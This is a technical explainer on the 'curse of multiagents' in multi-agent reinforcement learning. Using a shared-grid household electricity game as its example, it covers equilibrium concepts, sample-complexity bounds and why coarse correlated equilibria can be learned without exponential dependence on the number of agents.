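# The curse of multiagents in reinforcement learning and how aggregate-dependent rewards can avoid it

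## Markov games, equilibria and samples: what a reader needs first

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that brought more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn in the same environment at the same time, and each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. If a learner has to try every combination of the agents' actions, the number of trials it needs grows exponentially with the number of agents, a problem called the curse of multiagents.

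How much this matters depends on what the agents have to learn. Several groups showed in 2021 that agents can learn a coarse correlated equilibrium (a weak kind of stable joint behaviour, defined below) without the number of samples growing exponentially with the number of agents, whatever the rewards look like. Nash equilibria and team optima are harder to learn, and for them it can make a decisive difference if each agent's reward depends on the others only through an aggregate, such as the sum of their actions.

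### Households on one grid

Suppose N households buy electricity from one grid. In each period, the households simultaneously choose to buy 0, 1 or 2 units each, and the price per unit rises with the total. The grid also has a battery. Heavy buying drains it, and an empty battery makes electricity more expensive in the next period.

This is a Markov game, called a stochastic game in older work. The state is what all households can see before they choose, here the battery level and the weather, and S is the number of possible states. An action is one household's purchase. Household i has A_i possible actions (three here), and A_max is the largest A_i. A joint action consists of every household's purchase in the same period. Household i's reward is what the electricity is worth to it minus its bill. The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these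 probabilities depend only on the current state and joint action, not on earlier history. Each episode lasts H periods, after which the game restarts, and the agents play K episodes.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each period and state, the probability of each purchase. The value of a joint policy π to agent i is the total reward that i can expect over an episode:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s_1)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_{i,h}(s_h,\mathbf{a}_h)\,\middle|\,s_1\right]$$

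where $s_h$ and $\mathbf{a}_h$ are the state and the joint action at step h. Theorists usually rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so a value lies between 0 and H.

*Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a game close to this example, in which ten households with rooftop solar panels share a battery over five periods. Each household consumes 2, 3 or 4 kilowatt-hours per period. The price stays between 0.50 and 1.50 yuan per kilowatt-hour, rising with total demand and falling as the battery fills. The state combines the output of a public renewable plant, which has three possible levels in each period, with the battery level, a whole number from 0 to 12. The game therefore has at most 39 states per period, which is small by most standards, but each state has 59,049 joint actions.

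### Who would gain by switching?

A smaller version of the game has two households and one period. One unit is worth 6 to a household and two units are worth 15, because two units run the heater and one does not. The price per unit is 1, 2, 5 or 7.5 when the total number of units is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each cell gives household 1's payoff, then household 2's.

| | Household 2 buys 0 | Household 2 buys 1 | Household 2 buys 2 |
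|---|---|---|---|
| Household 1 buys 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 11 |
| Household 1 buys 1 | 5, 0 | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Household 1 buys 2 | 11, 0 | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The four cells in which both households buy something have the same payoffs as the Hawk-Dove game that *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (Mao and Başar, 2021) uses to illustrate the difference between kinds of equilibrium.

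In a Nash equilibrium, the agents act on independent policies and none of them gains by deviating alone. If both households buy one unit, each earns 4, but either could earn 5 by switching to two units while the other stays put, so this is not an equilibrium. If household 1 buys two units and household 2 buys one, they earn 5 and 1. Household 1 would earn only 4 or 0 by switching, and household 2 would earn 0 with either of its other choices, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Swapping the two households' purchases gives a second equilibrium. In a third, each household tosses its own fair coin to choose between one and two units and earns 2.5 on average.

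The deviation gap measures how far a joint policy is from this kind of stability. It is the most that any one agent could gain by changing its policy alone:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi)=\max_i\left[\max_{\pi_i'}V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi}\right]$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except i. "Both buy one" has a gap of 1, and a Nash equilibrium has a gap of 0. Learning from finite data rarely lands on exactly zero, so theorists accept any gap up to a tolerance ε and speak of an ε-approximate equilibrium. The tolerance has the units of the reward, which makes it meaningless until one knows the scale. In the simulated grid, for instance, Huang and colleagues add 2 to each reward and divide by 10, so a gap of 0.1 on their scale is worth one yuan per household per episode.

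More joint policies become stable if players can use a shared signal, which Nash equilibrium rules out. In Mao and Başar's example, a device draws a joint purchase at random and shows each household only its own part. It draws (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1) with probability one third each, and each household earns 10/3 on average. A household that ignores the device does no better. The other household buys one unit two thirds of the time, so always buying two also earns 10/3, and always buying one earns 3. Neither household gains by committing to a different policy before seeing the recommendation, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

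A correlated equilibrium (CE) must meet a stricter condition, that no agent gains by changing its action after seeing its recommendation. The arrangement in thirds also meets this condition. A household told to buy one unit knows that the other is equally likely to buy one or two, so it earns 2.5 on average whether it buys one or two. A household told to buy two earns 5, and would earn 4 if it switched to one.

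In a simpler arrangement, a coin toss decides which household buys two units and which buys none. Each household earns 5.5 on average. This is a CCE because no fixed purchase chosen before the toss does better. Always buying two earns 11 half the time and 0 the other half, and always buying one earns 3 on average. It is not a CE because the loser of the toss knows that the other household is buying two, and could earn 1 instead of 0 by buying one unit. A CCE is only stable among agents that cannot reconsider once the signal arrives. Assuming that they cannot is often fair for software under one operator, but doubtful for households with their own interests.

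Every Nash equilibrium is a CE and every CE is a CCE, in Markov games as in one-step games. But papers define CE slightly differently for games with several steps. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, let a deviating agent use the whole history of play when it swaps one action for another. Huang and colleagues let the swap depend only on the current step and state, so their CE protects against fewer deviations.

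### The team optimum is a different goal

Sometimes all agents receive the same reward, as they would if the grid operator paid each household the sum of the two payoffs. The natural goal is then the team optimum, the joint policy with the highest shared reward. In the table, the team optimum is for one household to buy two units and the other none, which gives a sum of 11.

Under the shared reward, "both buy one" is a Nash equilibrium even though its sum is only 8, because any single switch lowers the sum to 6 or 5. Raising the sum to 11 requires both households to switch at once. A deviation gap of zero is therefore no evidence that a team is doing well. The team optimum can also fail to be an equilibrium, as it does under separate rewards, where the household that buys nothing would rather buy one unit.

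### Samples, and what Õ leaves out

The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines sample complexity as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. For agents that learn by playing, samples are usually counted in episodes. Some results, including the monograph's results on Markov games, instead count single draws from a simulator that the learner can start from any state and joint action. An episode contains H transitions, so dividing a bound in draws by H converts it to episodes. Even after this conversion, the simulator gives the learner better access to data than playing does.

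Most results have the form K = Õ(C/ε²), where C depends on S, H and the numbers of actions. Halving the tolerated error therefore requires four times as many episodes. The Õ notation omits constant and logarithmic factors.

The number of agents can appear inside those logarithms. The guarantee that Jin and colleagues prove for CCE shows no dependence on N, but it hides a factor of log(N·H·S·A_max·K/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With the sizes of the simulated grid, 20,000 episodes and δ = 0.01, this factor is about 23 for ten households and about 28 for a thousand, so a hundred times as many agents increases it by about a fifth. This growth is tolerable, and it is what "independent of the number of agents" normally means in this literature. The hidden constant is a greater concern, because it makes an Õ bound a poor guide to how many episodes to run, even though the bound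 shows how that number grows.

### Why low regret leads to a CCE

There is a way to reach a CCE in which no agent needs to know that the others exist. Let the two households play the one-period game K times, with $u_i$ for the payoff of household i. Its regret is how much worse it did than the best single purchase in hindsight, holding the other household's actual purchases fixed:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_i(K)=\max_{a}\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_i(a,\mathbf{a}_{-i}^{k})-\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_i(\mathbf{a}^{k})$$

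The benchmark is hypothetical, because a real neighbour would have reacted to different purchases. It also differs from the benchmark for regret in single-agent work, which is the optimal policy.

Suppose the households play (1, 2), then (2, 1), then (1, 1). Household 1 earns 1 + 5 + 4 = 10. Buying two units every time would have earned 0 + 5 + 5 = 10, and buying one every time would have earned 9, so its regret is zero. Household 2's regret is also zero. Drawing one of the three joint purchases at random, with equal probability, gives the equilibrium in thirds from above.

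If we draw one of K past rounds at random and replay it, household i's expected payoff is its average payoff over those rounds. If it ignores the card and always plays some action a, its expected payoff is the average of what a would have earned in those rounds. The most it can gain by ignoring the card is therefore its regret divided by K. If every agent's regret grows more slowly than K, the deviation gap of average play shrinks to zero, and average play approaches a CCE. Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) states this as a theorem for two players, notes that it extends to more, and calls the argument folklore. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) defines a CCE directly as a joint distribution under which every player's expected regret is at most zero.

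The guarantee applies to the agents' average play, and their latest behaviour may keep cycling. It also requires each card to record both households' purchases together. If each household instead draws independently from its own record, it buys one unit with probability 2/3 and earns about 3.11, while always buying two would earn 3.33, so a gap of 0.22 returns. Agents that trained without communicating therefore still need a common random seed to carry out a CCE.

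To reach a CE, agents need low swap regret. This stricter measure compares an agent's record with how it would have done under rules such as "whenever you bought one, buy two instead". *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) states that repeated play of a one-step game converges to a CE if all players use learners whose average swap regret vanishes.

What an agent observes after each round affects how fast its regret falls. Under bandit feedback, it learns only the payoff of the action it chose, like a household that sees only its own bill. Under full feedback, it learns the payoff of every action it could have chosen. A household that knows the price rule and sees the total can work out these payoffs for a single period by recomputing its bill for 0, 1 and 2 units.

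Bandit feedback is enough in a one-step game. Good bandit learners reduce their average regret to about √(A_i/K) after K rounds, ignoring logarithms, so the gap reaches ε after roughly A_max/ε² rounds. That number depends on the three purchases open to each household, not on the number of combinations of purchases across households. Jin and colleagues treat this as established for one-step games. They address the problem that it does not carry over directly to Markov games, where today's purchases also change tomorrow's state.

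### The problem and its name

N agents start without knowing the transition rule, and perhaps without knowing the rewards. We want to know how many episodes they must play to find a joint policy whose deviation gap, or whose shortfall from the team optimum, is at most ε, and how that number grows with N. With only ten agents and ten actions each, a method that keeps a separate estimate for each joint action needs ten billion estimates per state.

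The name "curse of multiagents" comes from the V-learning paper that Chi Jin, Qinghua Liu, Yuanhao Wang and Tiancheng Yu posted in October 2021. They used it for the exponential growth of the set of joint actions, and asked whether decentralised learners could escape the consequences. Mao and Başar independently obtained a similar result for CCE, as did Song, Mei and Bai (2022) for both CCE and CE in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*. Jin and colleagues credit both groups. Neither group named the problem. Song and colleagues write of an "exponential blow-up" of the joint action space, and Mao and Başar of exponential dependence on the number of agents.

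The wording still varies. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (Huang, Mu and Chen, 2026) keeps "curse of multiagents". Chen and colleagues write "curse of multi-agency" and apply it to the growth in the number of samples, which is the sense that matters when the training budget is limited.

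## Count what grows with the number of agents

A household that can buy 0, 1 or 2 units has three options. Each of them can go with any of a second household's three purchases, which makes the nine cells of the payoff table above. A third household turns each of those nine cells into three. In general, the number of joint actions is the product of the individual action counts:

$$|\mathcal{A}|=\prod_{i=1}^{N}A_i$$

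If each household chooses among three purchases, $N$ households have $3^N$ joint actions. That is 59,049 for ten households, about 3.5 billion for twenty, and about 5 × 10^47 for a hundred. The total number of individual actions is only $3N$, or 30, 60 and 300 in the same three cases.

Giving the agents fewer actions slows this growth but does not stop it. A hundred households that can only buy or not buy still have about 10^30 joint actions. Finer control, with six purchase levels instead of three, would multiply the number of joint actions for ten households by 2^10, or 1,024.

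### Which objects have this size

The count matters only for objects that hold a separate number for every joint action, such as reward tables, transition tables and joint action-value functions (joint Q-functions). Agent i's joint Q-function gives its expected total reward from now until the end of the episode if the agents take a particular joint action now and follow their policies afterwards.

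The table below applies these counts to the simulated grid, with H = 5 and S = 39. It assumes that twenty households would face the same 39 states as ten. (If each household had its own battery, S would grow exponentially as well, a separate problem that comes up later with large populations.)

| Object | How many numbers | 10 households | 20 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards of all agents | N·H·S·∏A_i | 115 million | 13.6 trillion |
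| Transition probabilities | H·S²·∏A_i | 449 million | 26.5 trillion |
| Joint Q-functions of all agents | N·H·S·∏A_i | 115 million | 13.6 trillion |
| Correlated policy, written out in full | H·S·∏A_i | 11.5 million | 680 billion |
| State values of all agents | N·H·S | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| Each agent's own policy, all agents together | H·S·∑A_i | 5,850 | 11,700 |

A state value is the total reward that an agent can expect from that state onwards. Each agent has HS of these values, 195 in the grid, however many neighbours it has. Its policy needs HS·A_i numbers, because the policy covers only that agent's purchases.

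The correlated policy is in the upper part of the table only because that entry counts the policy written out in full. A joint policy with a shared signal may give each joint action a different probability, so a full list needs 59,049 probabilities per state and step. But the deck of K recorded rounds from the previous section is also a correlated policy for a one-step game, and it takes only K·N numbers. The reward table can also be smaller if the reward depends on the other agents only through an aggregate.

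Agents use the joint Q-function, rather than estimating only the values of their own three purchases, because the value of "buy two" depends on what the neighbours usually buy, and that keeps changing while the neighbours learn. The transition table stays fixed, since once all the actions are known, the chances of the next state are the same whatever policies produced those actions. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, give this as a main reason for their method, which trains for each agent a critic (a neural network that estimates Q-values) with every agent's action as an input. The critic's input grows only linearly with N, so nothing of size ∏A_i has to fit in memory, but the network has to estimate the values of nearly all joint actions from the few that the agents have tried.

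### Every cell needs many visits

A learner that fills in a table cannot guess in this way. It keeps a separate cell for each combination of step, state and joint action, and it cannot use what it learns about one cell to estimate another, even if the two differ only by one unit bought by one household. Song and colleagues describe the naive approach to a one-step game as querying the joint actions one by one. If ten households instead chose at random, they would need about 680,000 rounds on average to try all 59,049 joint actions.

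One visit is enough to learn a reward that never varies, but the next state is random and each visit gives only one draw, so estimating its probabilities accurately takes many visits. Suppose some joint purchase empties the battery half the time. The learner's estimate of that probability has a standard error of 0.16 after 10 visits and 0.016 after 1,000.

The standard baseline for this kind of learning is the algorithm from *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2020). It keeps a visit counter and an estimate of the transition probabilities for every cell. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step and computes an optimistic and a pessimistic Q-value for each agent in each cell by adding a bonus to the estimate or subtracting it. After n visits, the bonus is proportional to $H\sqrt{S/n}$. In each state, the algorithm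 then finds a Nash equilibrium, a CE or a CCE of the one-step game formed by the optimistic values, and the agents play it. Unvisited cells keep the highest possible value, H, which encourages the agents to try them. At the end, the algorithm returns the policy from the episode in which the optimistic and pessimistic values were closest.

Liu and colleagues prove that this finds an ε-approximate equilibrium of any of the three kinds within

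$$K=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^4S^2\prod_{i=1}^{N}A_i}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

episodes. A rough count gives the same expression. Errors add up over H steps, so the bonus in each cell should fall to about ε/H, which takes about H⁴S/ε² visits. There are HS∏A_i cells, and each episode visits H of them. Multiplying the cells by the visits and dividing by H gives the bound. This count pretends that the learner can spread its visits evenly, which the theorem does not require.

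For the simulated grid with ε = 0.1, the expression comes to about 5.6 trillion episodes. An Õ bound doesn't predict how many episodes learning will actually take, but there is a minimum that doesn't depend on the analysis. With five steps per episode, visiting every cell once takes at least 2.3 million episodes for ten households and 136 billion for twenty. Each additional household triples both the bound and this minimum.

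### The same trouble in policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods don't need a table of joint actions. After each episode, an agent adjusts its policy's parameters to make the actions it took more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. Averaged over many episodes, these adjustments follow the gradient, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. A single episode gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, and when agents share a reward, some of the noise comes from the randomness in the other agents' actions.

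Lowe and colleagues constructed an example in which this gets exponentially worse with N. The agents act once. Agent i chooses 1 with probability θ_i and 0 otherwise, and every θ_i starts at 0.5. The shared reward R is 1 if all agents choose 1, and 0 otherwise. From a single round, agent i's estimate of its gradient is

$$\hat g_i=R\left(\frac{a_i}{\theta_i}-\frac{1-a_i}{1-\theta_i}\right)$$

This is zero unless all N agents choose 1, which happens with probability 0.5^N, or about one round in a thousand for ten agents and one in a million for twenty. When it happens, every agent's estimate points in the right direction.

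Lowe and colleagues state a slightly different proposition from the one they prove. In the stated version, the agents receive a reward whenever all their actions match, whether all 0 or all 1. Under that reward, the true gradient at θ = 0.5 is exactly zero because the pulls towards 0 and 1 cancel, so there is no correct direction. The proof uses the reward described above, for which the result holds.

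Even then, the agents rarely step in a wrong direction, because they usually do not step at all. Lowe and colleagues observe that the variance of the estimate falls as N grows, but the gradient shrinks faster, so the ratio of signal to noise gets worse. The example is this hard because of its reward. If R were instead the share of agents that chose 1, the estimate from a single round would point the right way with probability one half for any odd N. It would point the wrong way about as often, so the agents would still have to average over many rounds, but the chance of a useful signal would no longer vanish as N grows.

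Later work gives a milder picture of the noise. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares two estimators for a team with a shared reward, one using the joint Q-function and the other using Q-values averaged over the other agents' actions. The extra variance of the first is at most proportional to N − 1, where N is the number of agents, so it can grow linearly with N but not exponentially.

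Kuba and colleagues also show how to remove N from that bound. COMA, an earlier policy-gradient method, subtracts a counterfactual baseline, which is the average value of agent i's possible actions with everyone else's actions held fixed. This cancels much of the noise from the other agents' actions. The remaining noise comes from the agent's own exploration, and Kuba and colleagues derive a better baseline to reduce it. In their small numerical example with three actions, this baseline cuts the variance from 1,015 under COMA to 673.

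A baseline cannot supply a missing signal, though. With COMA's baseline in the all-ones example, a round is informative if at least N − 1 agents choose 1, because when only one agent chooses 0, its update now reflects that its choice spoiled the result. This raises the chance of a correct step from 1/2^N to (N + 1)/2^N. For twenty agents, that is about one round in 50,000 instead of one in a million. This is a real improvement, but the chance still shrinks exponentially with N.

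Yang and Liu (2026) measured this growth in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. In their one-step congestion game, N agents each send one unit of demand to one of N resources and share the penalty for overloading. The variance of the standard estimator rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. This 640-fold increase for 300 times as many agents is somewhat faster than linear growth but far slower than exponential.

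Yang and Liu also write that the noise still grows with N in methods such as COMA, which seems to contradict Kuba and colleagues. The likely explanation is that Kuba and colleagues assume exact joint Q-values, whereas in practice the critic network has to learn them from the same noisy rewards.

Leaving out agents that have no effect on what agent i can influence also helps. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that dropping their value terms lowers the variance of i's gradient, by an amount that can grow linearly with the number of agents left out. Yang and Liu instead add a second training signal from an engineering model of how the system should run, such as with a balanced load across servers. In the congestion game, the variance of this signal levels off at about 2 from 100 agents onwards. This method requires an existing model good enough that moving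 towards its recommended state improves the real objective. As N grows, the weighting that minimises the variance relies almost entirely on that model.

### A large table does not prove that learning is slow

If electricity had a fixed price and there were no battery, a reward table over joint purchases would still have 59,049 entries for each household and state. But those entries would repeat the same three numbers, so each household could learn all it needed by trying its three purchases.

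The product can also disappear when the agents do affect each other. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Liu and colleagues' best bound for a Nash equilibrium is Õ(H³S·A_1A_2/ε²) episodes. They list an existing algorithm, Nash V-learning, with a bound of Õ(H⁶S(A_1 + A_2)/ε²). If each player has 100 actions, this replaces a factor of 10,000 with 200, but the dependence on H worsens from H³ to H⁶. The product came from estimating every pair of actions separately, which is not necessary for finding an equilibrium.

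For some tasks, the number of episodes does have to grow with the product of the action counts. Liu and colleagues prove that a learner that must finish exploring before it sees any rewards needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of H²S·A_1A_2/ε² episodes. The rewards could make any single cell decisive, however obscure, so the learner cannot skip any.

With more than two agents, researchers believed for longer that the number of samples needed had to grow with the size of the joint action table. Dai, Cui and Du (2024), in *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation*, describe this belief and credit Jin and colleagues with the first algorithm to escape the curse. Its bounds depend on A_max, the size of the largest individual action set, instead of the product of all the agents' action set sizes.

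The size of the answer is also a poor guide to how many samples are needed to find it. A Nash equilibrium for the ten households takes only 5,850 numbers to write down, but in some games any algorithm needs exponentially many samples to find even an approximate equilibrium.

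## Choose what the agents should learn: Nash equilibrium, correlated equilibrium or team optimum

If we know nothing about the rewards, the resources needed to learn a Nash equilibrium or the team optimum must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of agents, but those needed to learn a CE or a CCE of a one-step game need not. The impossibility results come from one-step games, and they hold for Markov games too because a one-step game is a Markov game with H = S = 1.

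### Nash equilibria and payoff queries

Theorists measure how much data an algorithm needs by counting payoff queries. In each query, the algorithm chooses a joint action, such as one purchase for every household, and receives the exact payoff of every agent. It can base each query on earlier answers, use randomness, and do unlimited computation between queries. An episode of a one-step game gives no more information than a query, and often less, because payoffs may be noisy and each agent may see only its own. A game that needs exponentially many queries therefore needs exponentially many episodes, and Song and colleagues use the query bounds this way.

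Some of the bounds concern a stricter approximate equilibrium, called well-supported, in which every action an agent plays must have an expected payoff within ε of its best action's. An ordinary ε-approximate Nash equilibrium allows an agent to occasionally play a terrible action if its average payoff stays within ε of the best it could get.

Babichenko (2018), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, which first circulated in 2013, proved that even randomised algorithms need exponentially many queries to find a well-supported equilibrium. For ordinary equilibria, the proof worked only if the tolerance shrank in proportion to 1/N. Chen, Cheng and Tang (2015), in *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria*, extended the result to ordinary equilibria with a fixed tolerance, but with a slightly smaller exponent. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing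 approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved the fixed-tolerance result with the full exponent, even for algorithms that only have to satisfy all but a small fixed share of the agents.

| Result | Actions per agent | Equilibrium | Tolerance ε (payoffs from 0 to 1) | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babichenko | 3,609 | well-supported | 1/20,000,000 | $16\cdot 2^{N/6}/N^4$ |
| Babichenko | 2 | well-supported | 1/14,000,000 | $2^{\Omega(N)}$ |
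| Babichenko | 2 | ordinary | 1/N | $2^{\Omega(N)}$ |
| Chen, Cheng and Tang | 2 | ordinary | small unspecified constant | $2^{\Omega(N/\log N)}$ |
| Rubinstein | 2 | ordinary, for most agents | small unspecified constant | $2^{\Omega(N)}$ |

The notation $2^{\Omega(N)}$ means at least $2^{cN}$ for some constant c > 0. Trying every joint action of N two-action agents takes $2^N$ queries, so the only possible improvement on Rubinstein's bound is a larger c.

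These theorems rule out a method that finds an approximate Nash equilibrium of every N-agent game, at every fixed tolerance, with a number of samples polynomial in N. A method that needs only polynomially many samples at every fixed tolerance must therefore assume something about the rewards. The theorems do not show that ten households need many episodes to come within one yuan of an equilibrium, because the constants are poor, as Babichenko acknowledges, and the tolerances are tiny. The bound in the first row is below one query for any number of agents from 3 to 149. In the second row, c is about 1/22,170, so the bound doubles only once for every 22,170 additional agents. Babichenko also notes that polynomially many queries are enough when ε is one half.

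The bounds also apply to most of the familiar learning rules. An algorithm can simulate one round of a rule based on regret, or on switching to better replies, with at most about N·A_max queries. Such a rule can't always reach a well-supported equilibrium in few rounds, because simulating it would then violate the query bound.

### A hidden path inside a game

Babichenko's proof starts from a search problem on an n-dimensional cube, which has $2^n$ corners. We take a random walk of $2^{n/3}$ steps along the cube's edges and cut out the loops to get a path. A searcher knows where the path starts and must find where it ends. The searcher can name any corner and learn whether the path passes through it and, if so, which corners come just before and after it.

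Following the path from its start takes exponentially long. Guessing a corner further along does not work either, because after n² more steps the random walk is almost equally likely to be at any corner, wherever it was before. A guess therefore hits a particular later point of the walk with probability at most about $2\cdot 2^{-n}$. Even with $2^{n/3}/n^4$ queries, the searcher finds the end with probability at most $3\cdot 2^{-n/3}$.

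The second step uses a 1989 construction by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis. It turns the path into a continuous function f that moves the points of a solid n-dimensional cube. Outside a small block at the end of the path, f moves every point by at least 1/88 in some coordinate. Computing f at a point requires only the information the searcher would learn at the corresponding corner.

Finally, f becomes a game between two groups of n players. Each player picks one of 3,609 evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. If the first group picks the vector a and the second picks b, the payoffs of player i in each group are

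$$u_i(a,b)=-(a_i-b_i)^2,\qquad v_i(a,b)=-(b_i-f_i(a))^2$$

The first group tries to copy the second group's choice, b, and the second group tries to match f(a), where a is the first group's choice. In a well-supported equilibrium, a is close to b and b is close to f(a), up to the spacing of the numbers. So f barely moves a, and the only points that f barely moves lie at the end of the path. Each payoff query reveals only one value of f, so finding the equilibrium takes at least as many queries as finding the end of the path.

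An ordinary equilibrium is harder to control, because many agents may each have a small chance of playing a bad action, and these chances add up. Chen, Cheng and Tang replace each agent with a group of about log N agents, and let payoffs depend on the majority action in each of the other groups. A group's majority almost never chooses badly, even though individual members may. Removing the rare bad majorities gives a well-supported equilibrium of the original game. The enlarged game has about N log N agents, which explains the smaller exponent.

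### Knowing the game does not make it easy to solve

An algorithm that knows every payoff still has to compute an equilibrium. With two players and n actions each, a learner can try all n² joint actions, so learning the payoffs takes little data. But *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) proves that no algorithm can find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in n and 1/ε, unless every problem in the class PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm.

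The standard PPAD problem is like the path search, except that the searcher has a short program that computes the previous and next corner. A solution always exists, but following the path to it may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD.

Two-player games are easier when the tolerance is fixed. An algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta takes $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, more than any polynomial but far less than an exponential. Rubinstein proves that no algorithm can be much faster if PPAD problems need exponential time.

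With many agents, a game can again need little data but a lot of computation. If a short program can compute the payoffs, an algorithm by Goldberg and Roth finds an approximate Nash equilibrium with polynomially many queries, but its running time is exponential. Rubinstein shows that finding an approximate equilibrium in such games is PPAD-hard, even with two actions per agent and a constant tolerance. Since polynomially many queries are enough for these games, the exponential query bounds must come from games whose payoffs have no short description. Goldberg and Turchetta (2014) point out in *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games* that the exponential bounds don't apply to games in which an agent's payoff depends on the others only through how many of them choose each action.

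Training agents requires both data and computation, and these are separate requirements. When the table-based algorithm of Liu and colleagues is used to find a Nash equilibrium, it needs a lot of data and must also solve a hard one-step game in each state. When it is used to find a CE or a CCE, it needs the same amount of data, but the one-step games are easy to solve. *Communication Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium in Two-Player Games* (2017) notes, for instance, that a linear program finds an exact CE of a two-player game in polynomial time.

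### A team looking for one joint action

A small example proves the exponential bound for the team optimum. N agents, each with A actions, share a reward of 1 at one joint action and 0 at all others. We choose the winning joint action uniformly at random and keep it hidden.

Every unsuccessful try returns 0, so it rules out one joint action and gives no hint about the rest. The best the team can do is to work through the joint actions in some order without repeating any. The winning one is equally likely to be at any position from 1 to $M=A^N$ in that order, so the average number of tries is

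$$\frac{1+2+\dots+M}{M}=\frac{A^N+1}{2}$$

With three possible purchases each, ten households need 29,525 tries on average to find the winning joint action, and twenty need about 1.7 billion. A team of ten that stops after 10,000 tries has only a 17% chance of having found it.

A generous tolerance does not make the team optimum easier to learn. A joint policy's expected reward is the probability that it plays the winning joint action, so to come within ε of the optimum, the team must play that action with probability at least 1 − ε. Even for ε = 1/2, the team has to know more or less which action wins. The known bounds for Nash equilibrium, by contrast, apply only at very small tolerances.

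Finding a Nash equilibrium of this game is trivial. If at least two agents are playing the wrong action, neither can earn the reward by switching alone, so the joint action is an exact Nash equilibrium with a reward of 0. A joint action is not an equilibrium only when exactly one agent is wrong, which is true of N(A − 1) joint actions, or 20 out of 59,049 for the ten households. If the households chose their purchases at random, none could raise its expected reward by more than 2/59,049 by deviating. If a training run ends with a deviation gap of almost zero, the households have most likely not learned the joint action that earns the reward.

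Song and colleagues show that Nash equilibria can be learned efficiently beyond this example. Their algorithm for Markov potential games, which include games with a shared reward, needs a number of episodes that grows with the sum of the agents' action counts instead of their product. It guarantees an equilibrium but not the team optimum.

As in the all-ones example, partial credit would make the task far easier. If the reward were the share of agents who match the winning joint action, the team could change one agent's action at a time and keep each change that raises the reward. That takes at most N(A − 1) + 1 tries, or 21 for ten households.

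### Why correlated equilibria escape

Low-regret learners reach an approximate CCE of a one-step game after roughly A_max/ε² rounds. Twenty households that play 1,000 rounds try at most 1,000 of their 3.5 billion possible joint purchases. Babichenko calls it surprising that anyone can recognise an approximate equilibrium after seeing so little of the game.

This is because checking a CCE involves only a small part of the game. The learners output a record of what they played, and we check it by finding what each household would have earned in the recorded rounds if it alone had bought something else. Each recorded joint purchase has 40 such variations, so 41,000 queries are enough to check the whole record. The remaining 3.5 billion joint purchases are irrelevant because no household can reach them from the record by deviating alone.

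A Nash equilibrium is also easy to check approximately by sampling. It is harder to find because the agents' choices must be independent, and averaging over time correlates them. In the game with two households, (1, 2) and (2, 1) are both Nash equilibria, but a coin toss between them is not, because both purchases then depend on the same coin. A coin toss between two CCEs is always a CCE, because an agent can gain no more by deviating from the mixture than the average of the most it could gain by deviating in each. Learners can therefore approach a CCE by averaging their play over time so that their mistakes average out, but this does not work for Nash equilibria in general.

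The same approach yields a CE if the agents keep their swap regret low, but it relies on randomness and a positive tolerance. Hart and Nisan (2013) proved in *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* that a deterministic algorithm needs exponentially many queries even for a ½-approximate CE, and that a randomised algorithm needs exponentially many for an exact one.

*On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) studies more generally when learners can avoid exponential dependence on N. In its setting, one central algorithm controls all agents and knows a set $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate games that contains the true one. If the algorithm tries to identify the true game, its error bound contains log|$\mathcal{M}$|, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one candidate. For one-step games with A actions per agent, log|$\mathcal{M}$|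 grows like $A^N$, because each joint action can have its own payoffs.

For CE and CCE, Foster and colleagues replace log|$\mathcal{M}$| with the logarithm of the number of deviations open to an agent. After K rounds, their algorithm finds a joint policy for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of all agents' gains from deviating is at most

$$O(N)\cdot\inf_{\gamma>0}\left\{D_\gamma(\mathrm{co}(\mathcal{M}))+\frac{\gamma}{K}\log\frac{N\max_i|\Pi_i'|}{\delta}\right\}$$

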